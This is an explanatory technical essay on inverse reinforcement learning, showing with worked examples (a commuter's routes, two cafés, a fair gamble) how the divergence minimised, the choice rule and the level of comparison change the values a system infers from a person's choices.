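# Which divergence a system minimises when it infers human values from choices

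## What is compared when values are inferred from choices?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone values from what she does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward, a numerical score for states and actions, and a computer searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a lot of it. IRL starts with the behaviour and infers the reward. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the machine-learning version to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and survey it alongside a branch of econometrics that has estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. Researchers in both fields assume that a person seeks reward, work out how she would behave under a candidate reward, compare that behaviour with the record of what she did, and adjust the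 reward until the two are close.

The inferred values then depend on how "close" is defined. The record and the model's behaviour are both probability distributions, and statisticians have many measures of the difference between two distributions, called divergences. A system that infers values has to use one of them, and its designers also have to decide which distributions to compare.

### A hundred mornings

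Suppose a commuter has three routes to work. From home she takes either the bridge, which leads straight to her office, or the river road, which later forks, with one route past the park and the other past the market. Over 100 mornings she takes the bridge 50 times, the park route 35 times and the market route 15 times.

Home and the fork are states, the situations in which she has a choice, and her turns are actions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Her recorded choices give a policy of 50/50 at home and 70/30 in favour of the park at the fork. A trajectory is one complete trip, for instance home, river road, fork, park, office. Real applications have a similar structure but are larger. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, collected over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and modelled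 the road network with more than 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (moves from one segment to the next).

There is more than one way to turn the hundred mornings into a distribution. The most detailed is the distribution over trajectories: 0.50 for the bridge, 0.35 for the park, 0.15 for the market. Alternatively one can forget which turns belonged to the same trip and count how often each turn occurs. She makes 150 turns in all, since the river road requires two, and they divide into 50 onto the bridge, 50 onto the river road, 35 towards the park and 15 towards the market. Those counts divided by 150 are her state-action occupancy. Dropping the actions as well leaves her state occupancy, which is two thirds home and one third fork. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe both kinds of occupancy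 as the frequencies one would get by running a policy for infinitely many trajectories and counting. (Some papers also give later visits less weight, which changes the numbers but not the idea.)

State occupancy, as defined here, doesn't reflect her liking for the park, because both turns at the fork start from the same state. If each stretch of road were a state, as in the taxi study, the park and the market would have their own frequencies. So how much a comparison of states can reveal depends partly on how the designer defines a state.

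### Copying her and explaining her

A system could copy the commuter by fitting a policy to her turns, as one fits a classifier to labelled examples. The policy would then go left and right about as often as she does. This is behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, and it doesn't assume that she is good at getting what she wants. IRL adds a claim about why she turns as she does. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) distinguish the two by their output, saying that imitation recovers the behaviour itself, while IRL recovers a reward that would produce the behaviour if maximised.

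The difference matters when the world changes. Suppose the city closes the bridge and opens a tunnel. The copied policy would still send half the trips over the bridge. It contains no estimate of how she would weigh a tunnel against a park, whereas a reward defined over minutes, hills and scenery does, though that estimate may be wrong. Rawat and Rust give two cases in which people have relied on such estimates. Economists inferred Danish car buyers' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes, which the historical record could not show because the tax had hardly varied. A team working with Google Maps data fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting route recommendations improved a measure of global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

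To get from choices to a reward one needs a choice rule, an assumed link from reward to behaviour. The obvious rule, that she always does what earns the most, fails at once on the commuter, since someone who strictly maximised a fixed reward would normally take the same route every morning. The standard repair is to let better options be more likely without being certain. For whole routes, writing R for the total reward along a route, the exponential choice rule is

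P(route) = exp(R(route)) / Σ exp(R(route′)),

with the sum running over all the routes she could take. Ziebart and colleagues derived it from a principle of maximum entropy, roughly that the model should commit to no preference the data do not require. Routes with equal reward come out equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a route's probability relative to the others by e, about 2.7. Applied to the hundred mornings, the rule puts the bridge ahead of the park by log(50/35), about 0.36 units, and ahead of the market by log(50/15), about 1.20. (All logarithms here are natural.) Only the gaps mean anything, because adding the same amount to all three routes changes no probability.

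The same idea works turn by turn. Assume the person maximises her expected reward plus a bonus for keeping her options open:

expected sum of [ r(s, a) + σ H(π(s)) ], where H(π(s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s).

H is the entropy of her policy in state s, which is largest when all her actions there are equally likely, and σ sets how much the bonus counts. The policy that maximises this sum is the soft-optimal policy,

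π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ).

Here Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ). As σ shrinks to zero, the person always takes the best action, and as σ grows, her choices approach random.

When σ = 1 and each road always leads where the map shows, the turn-by-turn version agrees with the rule for whole routes. For example, if all three routes have a reward of zero, the fork has value log 2 because two equally good options lie beyond it. At home, the river road is therefore twice as likely as the bridge, and each route gets a third of the trips.

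A nearly identical rule gives a different answer. It scores each turn by the best single route still open after it, ignoring how many routes there are. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the effect with three equally good paths. The path that branches off on its own has a probability of 50 per cent, and the two that share a first turn have 25 per cent each. Under this rule, the commuter's 50/50 split at home implies that she values the bridge and the park equally. Under the exponential rule for whole routes, she prefers the bridge by 0.36. Both models reproduce her hundred mornings perfectly, so every divergence between record and model is zero, yet they imply different preferences. Any test of how the divergence affects the inferred reward therefore has to hold the choice rule fixed.

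One also shouldn't take the entropy bonus too literally as psychology. Rawat and Rust remark that it is not clear why anyone would care about the entropy of her own policy. Economists derive the same formula differently. In their models, a person always chooses the best option, but her payoffs include shocks that the observer cannot see, such as how well she slept or whether she has a parcel to drop off. If those shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices look soft-optimal to the observer.

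### Two directions of one formula

The most common divergence in this literature is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

KL(P || Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it weights each outcome by its probability under P, so outcomes that are rare under P get little weight, however inaccurate their probabilities under Q are. Forward KL means KL(person || model), and reverse KL means KL(model || person).

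Look only at the commuter's turn at home. She splits 50/50 between the bridge and the river road. Suppose that under some candidate reward the model splits 90/10, which under the soft-optimal rule with σ = 1 corresponds to a lead of log 9, about 2.2 units, for the bridge over everything the river road offers. Then

forward KL = 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511,

reverse KL = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368.

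The forward figure is high mainly because she takes the river road on half her mornings and the model gives that a probability of one in ten. The reverse figure gives the river road only a tenth of the weight, and it is positive because the model predicts the bridge for nine trips in ten when she uses it for five.

The two divergences differ most when either the person or the model never makes a choice that the other sometimes makes. If the model never took the river road, forward KL would be infinite and reverse KL would be log 2, about 0.69. If instead she never took the river road and the model took it one time in ten, forward KL would be about 0.11 and reverse KL would be infinite. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) describes the same asymmetry for whole policies. Forward KL heavily penalises missing something the person does but does not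 explicitly penalise doing things she never did.

In practice, reverse KL is more likely to be infinite than forward KL. An exponential choice rule gives every available route some probability as long as rewards are finite, so forward KL stays finite too. Reverse KL becomes infinite if the person's record lacks one of those routes, and a perfectly acceptable route may not occur in a hundred mornings. One remedy is to shift a little probability onto the outcomes missing from the record before comparing. *MaD-RL* (2026), on training language models to match a target distribution, does this in its reverse-KL experiments.

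Both directions belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Choose a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and define

D_f(person, model) = Σ model(x) · f( person(x) / model(x) ).

The choice of f determines the penalty for a given ratio of probabilities. The table lists four choices, where u is the ratio and the last column gives the value for the commuter's 50/50 against the model's 90/10.

| Divergence | f(u) | Value |
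|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | u log u | 0.511 |
| Reverse KL | −log u | 0.368 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ [ u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) ] | 0.102 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | 0.400 |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the KL divergences from the person's and the model's choice distributions to the midpoint between them, so it is symmetric and at most log 2. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Each divergence has its own scale, so comparing the numbers down the column isn't meaningful. Inference depends on which reward makes a given divergence smallest.

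The direction of the divergence depends on both the function f and the order of the ratio it is applied to, which can confuse readers comparing papers. Ke and colleagues list −log u as reverse KL, while *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists it as forward KL. Both labels are correct, because Ke and colleagues divide the person's probability by the model's, and the later paper's labels fit the opposite ratio. Ghasemipour and colleagues change the order within one paper, writing the person first when they introduce their method and the model first in the table that summarises it.

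### Where a divergence can enter

So far the divergence has been a fitting loss. The system varies the reward, and the loss measures how far the behaviour implied by that reward is from the recorded choices. The same formula is also used in two other ways, with different inputs.

One of them is inside the person's own assumed objective. The entropy bonus is a KL divergence in disguise, since for n available actions

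H(π) = log n − KL(π || uniform).

*IRIS* (2025), a paper on image generation, uses this identity to show that minimising KL(policy || uniform) amounts to maximising entropy. A soft-optimal commuter is therefore penalised for departing from an even split. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) allows other penalties, letting the person maximise reward minus any strongly convex penalty on her policy. Some penalty is useful, because without one a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and so "explains" anybody. But choosing a penalty means assuming how people decide. Shannon entropy, the H above, yields the exponential rule, while under Tsallis entropy a person can give poor options a probability of exactly zero.

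A divergence can also enter after the inference, when an engineer trains a new policy on the inferred reward. In Sun and van der Schaar's description of training language models from human preferences, the trainer maximises the reward model's score while a KL penalty keeps the policy near a fixed reference policy. Papers on this step also distinguish forward from reverse KL. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two on mathematical reasoning with a small language model and reports that reverse KL works better. Both directions compare the policy in training with the reference policy, so the result is not evidence about which direction recovers a person's values more faithfully.

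The commuter example shows how easily the positions are confused. The reverse KL between the model's 90/10 split and her own 50/50 split was 0.368. This is also the penalty that a soft-optimal chooser with σ = 1 incurs for a 90/10 split between two roads, because her even split is also the uniform distribution. And if an engineer used her past behaviour as the reference policy for a new self-driving car, 0.368 would be the car's penalty for taking the bridge nine times in ten. The arithmetic is the same in all three cases, but only the reverse KL between model and record measures how well a reward explains her choices.

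There is also a real mathematical link between the person's assumed objective and later training, which adds to the confusion. Suppose the inferred reward for each turn is the logarithm of the person's own probability of making it, which is one of the rewards that fits her exactly. Train a new policy on that reward with an entropy bonus of the same size. For a single choice the objective is

Σ π(a) log π_person(a) + H(π) = −KL(π || π_person),

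so the new policy minimises reverse KL to the person, whatever loss produced the reward in the first place. Jeon and colleagues prove the general version for sequences of choices, in which each penalty brings its own divergence with it. A project can therefore fit its reward with forward KL and train its robot with reverse KL, and a paper stating that the method "minimises reverse KL" will be true of the robot and false of the inference.

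Specialists also disagree about which divergence a given algorithm minimises. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning is a widely used algorithm that trains a classifier to tell the person's behaviour from the model's. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that it minimises reverse KL between state-action occupancies, and Jeon and colleagues repeated the claim. *f-IRL* (2020) disputes it, arguing that the original derivation replaces the algorithm's specially structured classifier with an ordinary one.

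Two systems infer a commuter's values from her choices on the same hundred mornings. They assume the same choice rule and can represent the same set of rewards. They differ only in the divergence they minimise between her behaviour and the behaviour their models predict. Do they attribute different values to her?

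## What does fitting whole trajectories by maximum likelihood minimise?

Suppose the first system picks the reward that makes the commuter's hundred mornings most probable. This is maximum likelihood, which Ziebart and colleagues used to fit their taxi drivers' reward. It minimises the forward KL divergence between the commuter's trajectories and the model's.

### From matched averages to a reward

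Maximum entropy IRL, the method used in the taxi study, describes each trajectory τ by a list of features f(τ), quantities that might matter to the traveller. The taxi model had 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of its features, R(τ) = θ · f(τ), and the task is to find the weights θ.

The first requirement is that the model's average features equal the person's. Ziebart and colleagues took this from a 2004 result by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. If the person's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a model with the same averages gets the same average reward as she does, whatever the weights are.

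Many models can meet that requirement. Suppose the only feature is travel time, and the bridge takes 20 minutes while the park and market routes take 25 each. The commuter averages 22.5 minutes. Any model that gives the bridge a probability of 0.50 matches that average, however it divides the other 0.50 between the park and the market. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those with the right averages, which here gives 0.50 to the bridge and 0.25 to each of the other routes.

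In general one maximises −Σ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to the feature constraints and to the probabilities summing to one. Attach a multiplier θ to the feature constraints and a multiplier λ to the sum, then set the derivative with respect to each P(τ) to zero:

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ · f(τ) + λ = 0,

which rearranges to

P(τ) = exp(θ · f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ · f(τ)).

This is the exponential choice rule applied to whole routes, with the multipliers as the reward weights. For the commuter, the bridge must be as likely as the other two routes together, so exp(20θ) = 2 exp(25θ) and θ = −(log 2)/5. Each extra minute lowers her reward by about 0.139 units.

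### Likelihood and forward KL

The same weights come out of maximum likelihood. Write person(τ) for the share of the record that each trajectory makes up. The average log-likelihood of the record is

L(θ) = Σ person(τ) log P(τ),

and forward KL can be split into two parts:

KL(person || model) = Σ person(τ) log person(τ) − L(θ).

The first part depends only on her behaviour, not on θ, so any increase in L reduces forward KL by the same amount. For the commuter and the minutes-only model, the first part is −0.999 and L is −1.040, so the divergence is 0.041. *f-IRL* accordingly lists maximum entropy IRL as a forward-KL method over trajectories. The identity holds for any maximum likelihood fit, so economists who estimate preferences this way from sequences of choices also minimise forward KL, though they seldom describe it that way.

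The remaining 0.041 arises because minutes alone can't distinguish the park route from the market route. Adding a second feature, equal to 1 on the park route and 0 elsewhere, lets the model reproduce her mornings exactly. The weights are now −0.241 per minute and 0.847 for the park, so the park is worth about three and a half minutes to her. The estimated penalty per minute has also risen by nearly three quarters, although only the reward class has changed and the data, the choice rule and the divergence are the same as before.

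The identity also implies that when two models are scored on the same trips, the person's own entropy cancels, so the gap in average log-likelihood equals the gap in forward KL. In the taxi study, the maximum entropy model scored −6.85 per trip. The rival model, which scores each turn by the best route still open after it, scored −7.91, so its forward KL was higher by 1.06. That is a sizeable difference between choice rules, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers fitted the maximum entropy model over a restricted set of fairly good routes, and normalising over fewer routes can itself raise the probability of each. Their optimisation method also discouraged large weights, so the reported reward didn't exactly minimise forward KL.

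### The gradient, and why the fit matches state visits

To find the best weights, differentiate the log-likelihood. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the model's average feature vector, so

gradient of L = (person's average features) − (model's average features).

At θ = 0, the commuter's model treats all three routes as equally likely and averages 23.3 minutes, compared with her 22.5. The gradient is −0.83, so the next step lowers θ and makes longer routes less likely. At θ = −0.139 the averages match and the gradient is zero. When actions have deterministic outcomes, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global maximum, so following the gradient upward leads to the best fit.

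A real map has too many routes to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the destination, adding up at each state the exponentiated rewards of all the routes onward. The ratios of those sums give the probability of each turn. A second pass runs forwards from the start and computes the expected number of visits to each state under the model, which is enough to calculate the gradient.

Now suppose the designer doesn't want to guess at features and gives every state its own free reward number. The features of a trajectory are then simply its visits to each state, and the gradient for a state is

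(person's visits to it) − (model's visits to it).

At the best fit, all of these are zero. Although the objective compares whole trajectories, the fitted model is only guaranteed to match the person's state visits.

On Saturdays the commuter goes first to the library or the pool, then to the bakery or the fishmonger. Over 100 Saturdays she goes from the library to the bakery 40 times and to the fishmonger 10 times, and from the pool to the bakery 10 times and to the fishmonger 40 times. She visits each of the four places 50 times. A reward of zero everywhere matches those visits exactly, so it is the maximum likelihood answer, and it predicts 25 Saturdays for each combination. Any divergence between the observed and predicted state visits is zero. The forward KL between trajectories is 0.193, and no reward on states alone can lower it, because such a reward can't capture how her second stop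 depends on her first.

### One divergence, two sets of policies

A trajectory is a sequence of actions and their outcomes, so its probability is a product:

P(τ) = start(s₀) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ) T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

Here T is the probability that the world moves to the next state after an action. The person and the model face the same world, so in the ratio of their probabilities the start and transition terms cancel. What remains is

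KL(person || model) = Σ over steps t of the average, over the states the person is in at step t, of KL(π_person(· | s) || π_model(· | s)).

This is the chain rule for KL, which turns a comparison of whole trajectories into a sum of comparisons between single choices, each weighted by how often the person faces that choice. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the log-likelihood the same way, into one term per action and a remainder that doesn't depend on the reward.

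At home, the commuter and the minutes-only model both split 50/50, so that choice contributes nothing to the divergence. At the fork she splits 70/30 and the model splits 50/50, a divergence of 0.082. She reaches the fork on half her mornings, so the total is 0.041, the same figure found above by comparing routes. On Saturdays the first choice contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.193.

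The formula assumes that her choices depend only on her current state. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that habits, memory and information the analyst doesn't have can break that assumption. If the Saturday model's states didn't record where she was before the second stop, no policy could reproduce the pattern, and some divergence would remain under every reward.

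If the system may choose any policy, it can bring each term of the sum to zero separately by setting each action's probability to the frequency with which she took it in that state. This is behavioural cloning by maximum likelihood. It minimises the same divergence as maximum entropy IRL, forward KL over trajectories, but over a different hypothesis class. Behavioural cloning searches over all policies, while IRL searches only over those that are soft-optimal for some reward in its class.

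Under this restriction, the system can't adjust the commuter's choices separately, because a weight on minutes affects her turn at home and every other turn where the options differ in length. This usually makes the fit to the record worse. On Saturdays, for example, cloning would reach a divergence of zero, while the state-only reward gets no lower than 0.193. But the formula contains no terms for states she never visits, so cloning leaves the policy there undetermined. Weights on features still imply a choice in those states, as with the new tunnel.

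How much IRL adds to cloning depends on how tightly it restricts the reward. If the reward can take any value for each state-action pair, setting r(s, a) = log π(a | s) makes π soft-optimal for any policy π that gives every action some probability. IRL and cloning then have the same hypothesis class and fit equally well, so the fit is no evidence that the person was pursuing anything.

### When outcomes are partly luck

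So far every road has led where the map shows. When outcomes are random, the probability of a trajectory has to include the odds of what happened. Ziebart and colleagues adapted their formula by multiplying the exponentiated reward by those odds:

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) × Π T(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) / Z.

They presented this as an approximation that is reasonable if randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour. It did no harm in the taxi study, which modelled the roads as deterministic, but it can be very inaccurate in other settings.

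Take one choice. A safe option pays 1. A gamble pays 3 or −3 with equal chance, so it is worth nothing on average. The trajectory formula gives the three possible outcomes these weights:

safe: e¹ = 2.72; gamble and win: ½e³ = 10.04; gamble and lose: ½e⁻³ = 0.02.

The two gambling outcomes have 79 per cent of the total weight. In the causal-entropy model, a soft-optimal chooser instead compares an expected reward of 0 for gambling with 1 for not gambling, so it gambles with probability 1/(1 + e), about 27 per cent.

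| | Trajectory model | Causal-entropy model |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the safe option | 21.3% | 73.1% |
| Gambles and wins | 78.5% | 13.4% |
| Gambles and loses | 0.2% | 13.4% |
| Value placed on the gamble | 2.31 | 0 |

The middle rows show that 99.8 per cent of gambles win under the trajectory model, even though the coin is fair. This error arises because weighting a trajectory by its exponentiated reward makes high-reward trajectories more likely, whether the reward came from a good decision or a lucky toss.

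Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, attributes the fault to an assumption that the chooser can influence the world's dynamics as well as her own actions, with a penalty that grows with the distortion. In the example, she would raise the coin's chance of winning from 50 to 99.8 per cent. The shifted gamble has an expected reward of 2.99, the penalty is 0.68 (a KL divergence between the shifted coin and the fair one), and the difference is the 2.31 in the table. Gleave and Toyer give a starker case, simplified from Ziebart's 2010 doctoral thesis. A long, sure path leads to a reward of 1, and a shortcut leads to either the same reward or −100, with equal chance. If later rewards are discounted steeply enough, the trajectory model makes the shortcut more likely, although the sure path always has the higher expected reward.

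Someone who overrates her luck might gamble 79 per cent of the time. But she would still lose half her gambles, and the trajectory model predicts that she would almost never lose. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) suggests reading the trajectory distribution as a policy that varies over time. That reading fails here, because no policy makes a fair coin land in her favour 99.8 per cent of the time.

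The same example can be used for inference. An observer sees a person gamble 27 per cent of the time, knows that the stakes are worth 3 and −3 to her, and wants to know what the safe option is worth. The causal-entropy model gives 1. In the trajectory model, the gamble is already worth 2.31, so the safe option must be worth 3.31 to explain why she mostly declines. That would mean she values the safe option more than winning the gamble. Both estimates minimise forward KL on the same record, so the difference between them comes entirely from the choice rule.

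If the observer doesn't know the stakes either, the trajectory model's best fit is even stranger, because it values winning and losing equally, each one unit below the safe option. She wins as often as she loses, and the model treats more frequent outcomes as more valued after allowing for the odds. By the chain rule, the transition terms in the forward KL cancel only if the model uses the real odds. The trajectory model distorts them, so its forward KL contains an extra term for the mismatch between the real coin and the distorted one. This term is 2.31 per gamble at stakes of 3 and −3, and the fit can remove it only by making winning and losing equally good. Fitting the causal-entropy model shows only that the average of the two stakes is one unit below the safe option. It leaves the gap between them undetermined, since her choices provide no evidence about it.

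Snoswell and colleagues called the 2008 model's derivation for random worlds heuristic and replaced it with a rigorous one. In their derivation, the model is the distribution with the smallest KL(model || dynamics), where "dynamics" means the world's own dynamics, among those that match the person's features. This divergence defines the choice rule, and the fit to the data still minimises forward KL. They also found that the published algorithms computed the gradient only approximately when outcomes are random, which Ziebart confirmed to them. In their experiments, an exact algorithm recovered rewards better, but it uses the same formula, so it still predicts 79 per cent.

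### Causal entropy

The remedy is to change which entropy the model maximises. For a whole trajectory,

entropy of trajectories = entropy of the person's choices + entropy of the world's responses.

A model that maximises the total gets credit for unpredictability that the person didn't create. A fair coin adds log 2, about 0.69, to the score of any option that involves one. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes this as a bonus that draws policies towards the most random parts of the environment. Causal entropy is the first part alone,

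H(actions || states) = expected sum of −log π(aₜ | sₜ),

in which each choice depends only on what has already happened. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, introduced the principle, and Ziebart developed it in his thesis.

Maximising causal entropy while matching the person's average features gives the soft-optimal policy. One computes it backwards from the last step, as before, with a single change. With V for the value of a state, as defined earlier, and σ = 1, the two versions are

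trajectory model: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp(V(next state)) ],

causal-entropy model: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(next state) ].

In the first line, a very good outcome dominates the average even if it is unlikely. The second line weights outcomes by their actual probabilities. Levine derives the second line by fixing the dynamics and letting only the policy vary. If every action has only one possible outcome, there is only one value to average, so the two lines are the same. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical in this case. Both models therefore lead to the same inferences about the commuter's mornings and Saturdays.

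The economists' hidden-shock models also have the second form. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026) proves that these models give the same policy and distribution of trajectories as the entropy bonus, even when transitions are random, provided the shocks have mean zero and the scales match.

Causal entropy is still the standard choice for random worlds. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses it for large populations of interacting agents. But *f-IRL* still uses the older formula, which multiplies a trajectory's probability under the world's dynamics by its exponentiated reward. This gives the correct soft-optimal distribution only in deterministic worlds. Gleave and Toyer point out that guided cost learning, which estimates the gradient from sampled trajectories, also assumes deterministic dynamics, as do many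 of the main results about adversarial IRL.

With the causal-entropy model, the transition terms cancel again, so forward KL over trajectories is still a sum of divergences between choices. The gradient is still the person's average features minus the model's, but the model's averages now come from running its policy through the real dynamics. With a finite record, this gradient is only approximate. Suppose the person gambles on a fair coin in 27 of 100 choices and wins 18 times. The likelihood of her choices depends only on the 27 gambles, but her feature averages also include the 18 wins, while a model that gambles just as often would win 13.5 times on average. Gleave and Toyer's proof that feature matching and maximum likelihood agree assumes that the recorded outcomes follow the true odds, which they consider a reasonable approximation when the record is large. In a short record, her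 good luck shifts the feature-matching gradient as if it were evidence about what she wants, even when the choice rule is right.

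## What is lost when visited states are matched instead of whole trajectories?

Maximum likelihood needs only the model's probabilities for the trips that occurred. Most other divergences also require an estimate of the person's own distribution over trajectories, which takes a great deal of data. Thirty choices between two actions can come out in more than a billion ways, so a few hundred trips of that length will include almost none of the possible sequences. Ke and colleagues give this as their reason for comparing average state-action frequencies instead. Other methods compare state frequencies alone. With either approach, a system can match the person's frequencies perfectly and still infer the wrong values.

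### Why coarser comparisons give smaller divergences

For any f-divergence, and for trajectories that all have the same number of steps T,

D_f(trajectories) ≥ D_f(state-action pairs) ≥ D_f(states).

Ke and colleagues proved that the trajectory divergence is at least as large as each of the other two divergences, and the same argument relates those two to each other.

To see why, draw a trajectory τ from the person's distribution, pick one of its T steps at random, and write down the state-action pair z at that step. Over many draws, the pairs occur with the frequencies of her state-action occupancy. Do the same for the model. The chance of picking z from a given trajectory depends only on the trajectory, not on who produced it, so it cancels from the ratio:

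person(τ, z) / model(τ, z) = person(τ) / model(τ).

Recording z alongside τ therefore leaves the divergence unchanged. Now throw τ away and keep only z. The new ratio is an average of the old ones,

person(z) / model(z) = Σ model(τ | z) · person(τ) / model(τ),

with the sum running over the trajectories that contain z. Because f is convex, f of an average is at most the average of f (Jensen's inequality). Multiplying by model(z) and adding up over all pairs gives the state-action divergence on the smaller side and the trajectory divergence on the larger. Throwing away the action in z and keeping the state gives the second inequality.

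The condition about length matters. Suppose a person makes a one-turn trip on 99 mornings in 100 and a nine-turn trip on the other, while the model takes the long trip on 10 mornings in 100. The forward KL between trajectories is 0.071. If all the turns are pooled, each long trip counts nine times as much as a short one, and the forward KL between state-action frequencies is 0.406, larger than the trajectory divergence instead of smaller. Padding the short trips with "already arrived" steps restores the usual order.

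For KL the size of the gap has a simple meaning:

KL(trajectories) − KL(pairs) = Σ person(z) · KL( person(τ | z) || model(τ | z) ).

Once we know one randomly chosen step of a trajectory, the gap is the average difference that remains between the person's and the model's distributions over the rest of it.

### Routine and variety

In a world with two cafés, a person and a model each take ten steps, either staying where they are or switching to the other café at each one. The person stays with probability 0.9 and the model with probability 0.5. Each is equally likely to start in either café.

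Neither of them favours one café over the other, so both spend half their time in each, and every divergence between their state frequencies is zero. Their state-action frequencies differ. The person's steps are 45 per cent staying and 5 per cent switching in each café, compared with 25 per cent for each pair under the model. The forward KL is

0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.368.

Over whole trajectories, each of the ten choices contributes the same amount, which makes 3.68.

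| What is compared | Forward KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| States | 0 | 0 |
| State-action pairs | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| Trajectories of ten choices | 3.68 | 0.875 |

The KL gap between the last two rows is 3.31, or nine times 0.368, because an observer who knows one choice still has nine to learn about. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so it rises much less. Ke and colleagues say their formula for the gap holds for every f-divergence, but the algebra works only for KL. For example, with two choices instead of ten, the total variation is 0.56 between trajectories and 0.40 between pairs, so the gap is 0.16, but the formula gives 0.40.

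Under the soft-optimal rule with σ = 1, someone who stays nine times in ten values staying 2.20 units more than switching, and someone who switches nine times in ten values it 2.20 units less. Both divide their time equally between the cafés, so a system that infers reward by matching states gets a perfect fit from a difference of 2.20, −2.20 or anything in between. It therefore cannot distinguish a preference for routine from a preference for variety. Matching state-action pairs or trajectories gives 2.20 for the person who usually stays.

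Averaging over trajectories removes the information that distinguishes the person from the model. The person makes all ten choices in the same café 39 per cent of the time and the model only 0.2 per cent, so a few separate records would show the difference. But half of her long stays are in one café and half in the other, so when the records are pooled, each café gets half the visits, just as it does in the model.

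On the commuter's Saturdays, maximum likelihood also matched only her visits, because the reward could depend only on states. Here the reward class includes a reward for staying, and the failure comes entirely from comparing visited states instead of whole trajectories.

### When state-action pairs are enough

A policy is memoryless if each choice depends only on the current state. For such a policy, state-action frequencies contain everything. Divide the frequency of each action in a state by the total for that state, and the result is the policy:

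π(a | s) = occupancy(s, a) / Σ occupancy(s, a′).

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) proves the general result for tasks in which later visits count for less. A set of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy if, at every state, visits equal starts there plus discounted arrivals. Each possible occupancy belongs to exactly one memoryless policy, given by the ratio of state-action visits to state visits, though, as with cloning, her policy remains undetermined in states she never visits.

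If the model has the same occupancy (state-action frequencies) as a memoryless person, it also makes the same choices in every state she visits and so generates the same trajectories. One divergence is therefore zero exactly when the other is. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used this correspondence to reinterpret IRL as a procedure for matching occupancies. They showed that if the reward can take any value for each state-action pair, with no penalty on large values, maximum causal entropy IRL produces a policy with exactly the person's occupancy.

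The model also has to be memoryless. In a task with a fixed number of steps, a soft-optimal policy usually changes as the end approaches, so the state has to include the step number.

Reaching zero together is also weaker than always agreeing. When no reward fits exactly, the two comparisons can favour different ones. For a memoryless person and model in the same world, the chain rule gives

KL(pairs) = KL(states) + KL(trajectories) / T.

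Matching pairs thus adds a penalty for being in the wrong states, on top of the penalty for making the wrong choices there.

Suppose a woman out for a walk comes to two corners. At the first she turns left half the time. At the second, whichever street she is on, she turns left nine times in ten. The model has one number to adjust, a reward θ for each left turn, so it has to turn left with the same probability at both corners. Minimising forward KL gives three different answers:

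| What is compared | Left-turn probability | Inferred θ |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| State-action pairs | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| States | 0.50 | 0 |

The trajectory fit averages 50 and 90 per cent. In the fit to pairs, the first corner counts twice because a wrong turn there also puts the model on the wrong street for the second. The fit to states leaves out the second turn because she makes no choice after it, so the street it leads to isn't counted. All three rows use the same direction of divergence, choice rule and reward class, yet her inferred liking for left turns ranges from 0.85 to zero.

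### Values that depend on history

People's choices often depend on what has already happened. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that for any policy that uses its history, some memoryless policy has exactly the same state-action frequencies, or occupancy. This holds if the expected number of visits is finite or later visits are discounted, though their actual condition is somewhat weaker. Their example is a world with one state and two actions, one that repeats the state and one that ends the episode.

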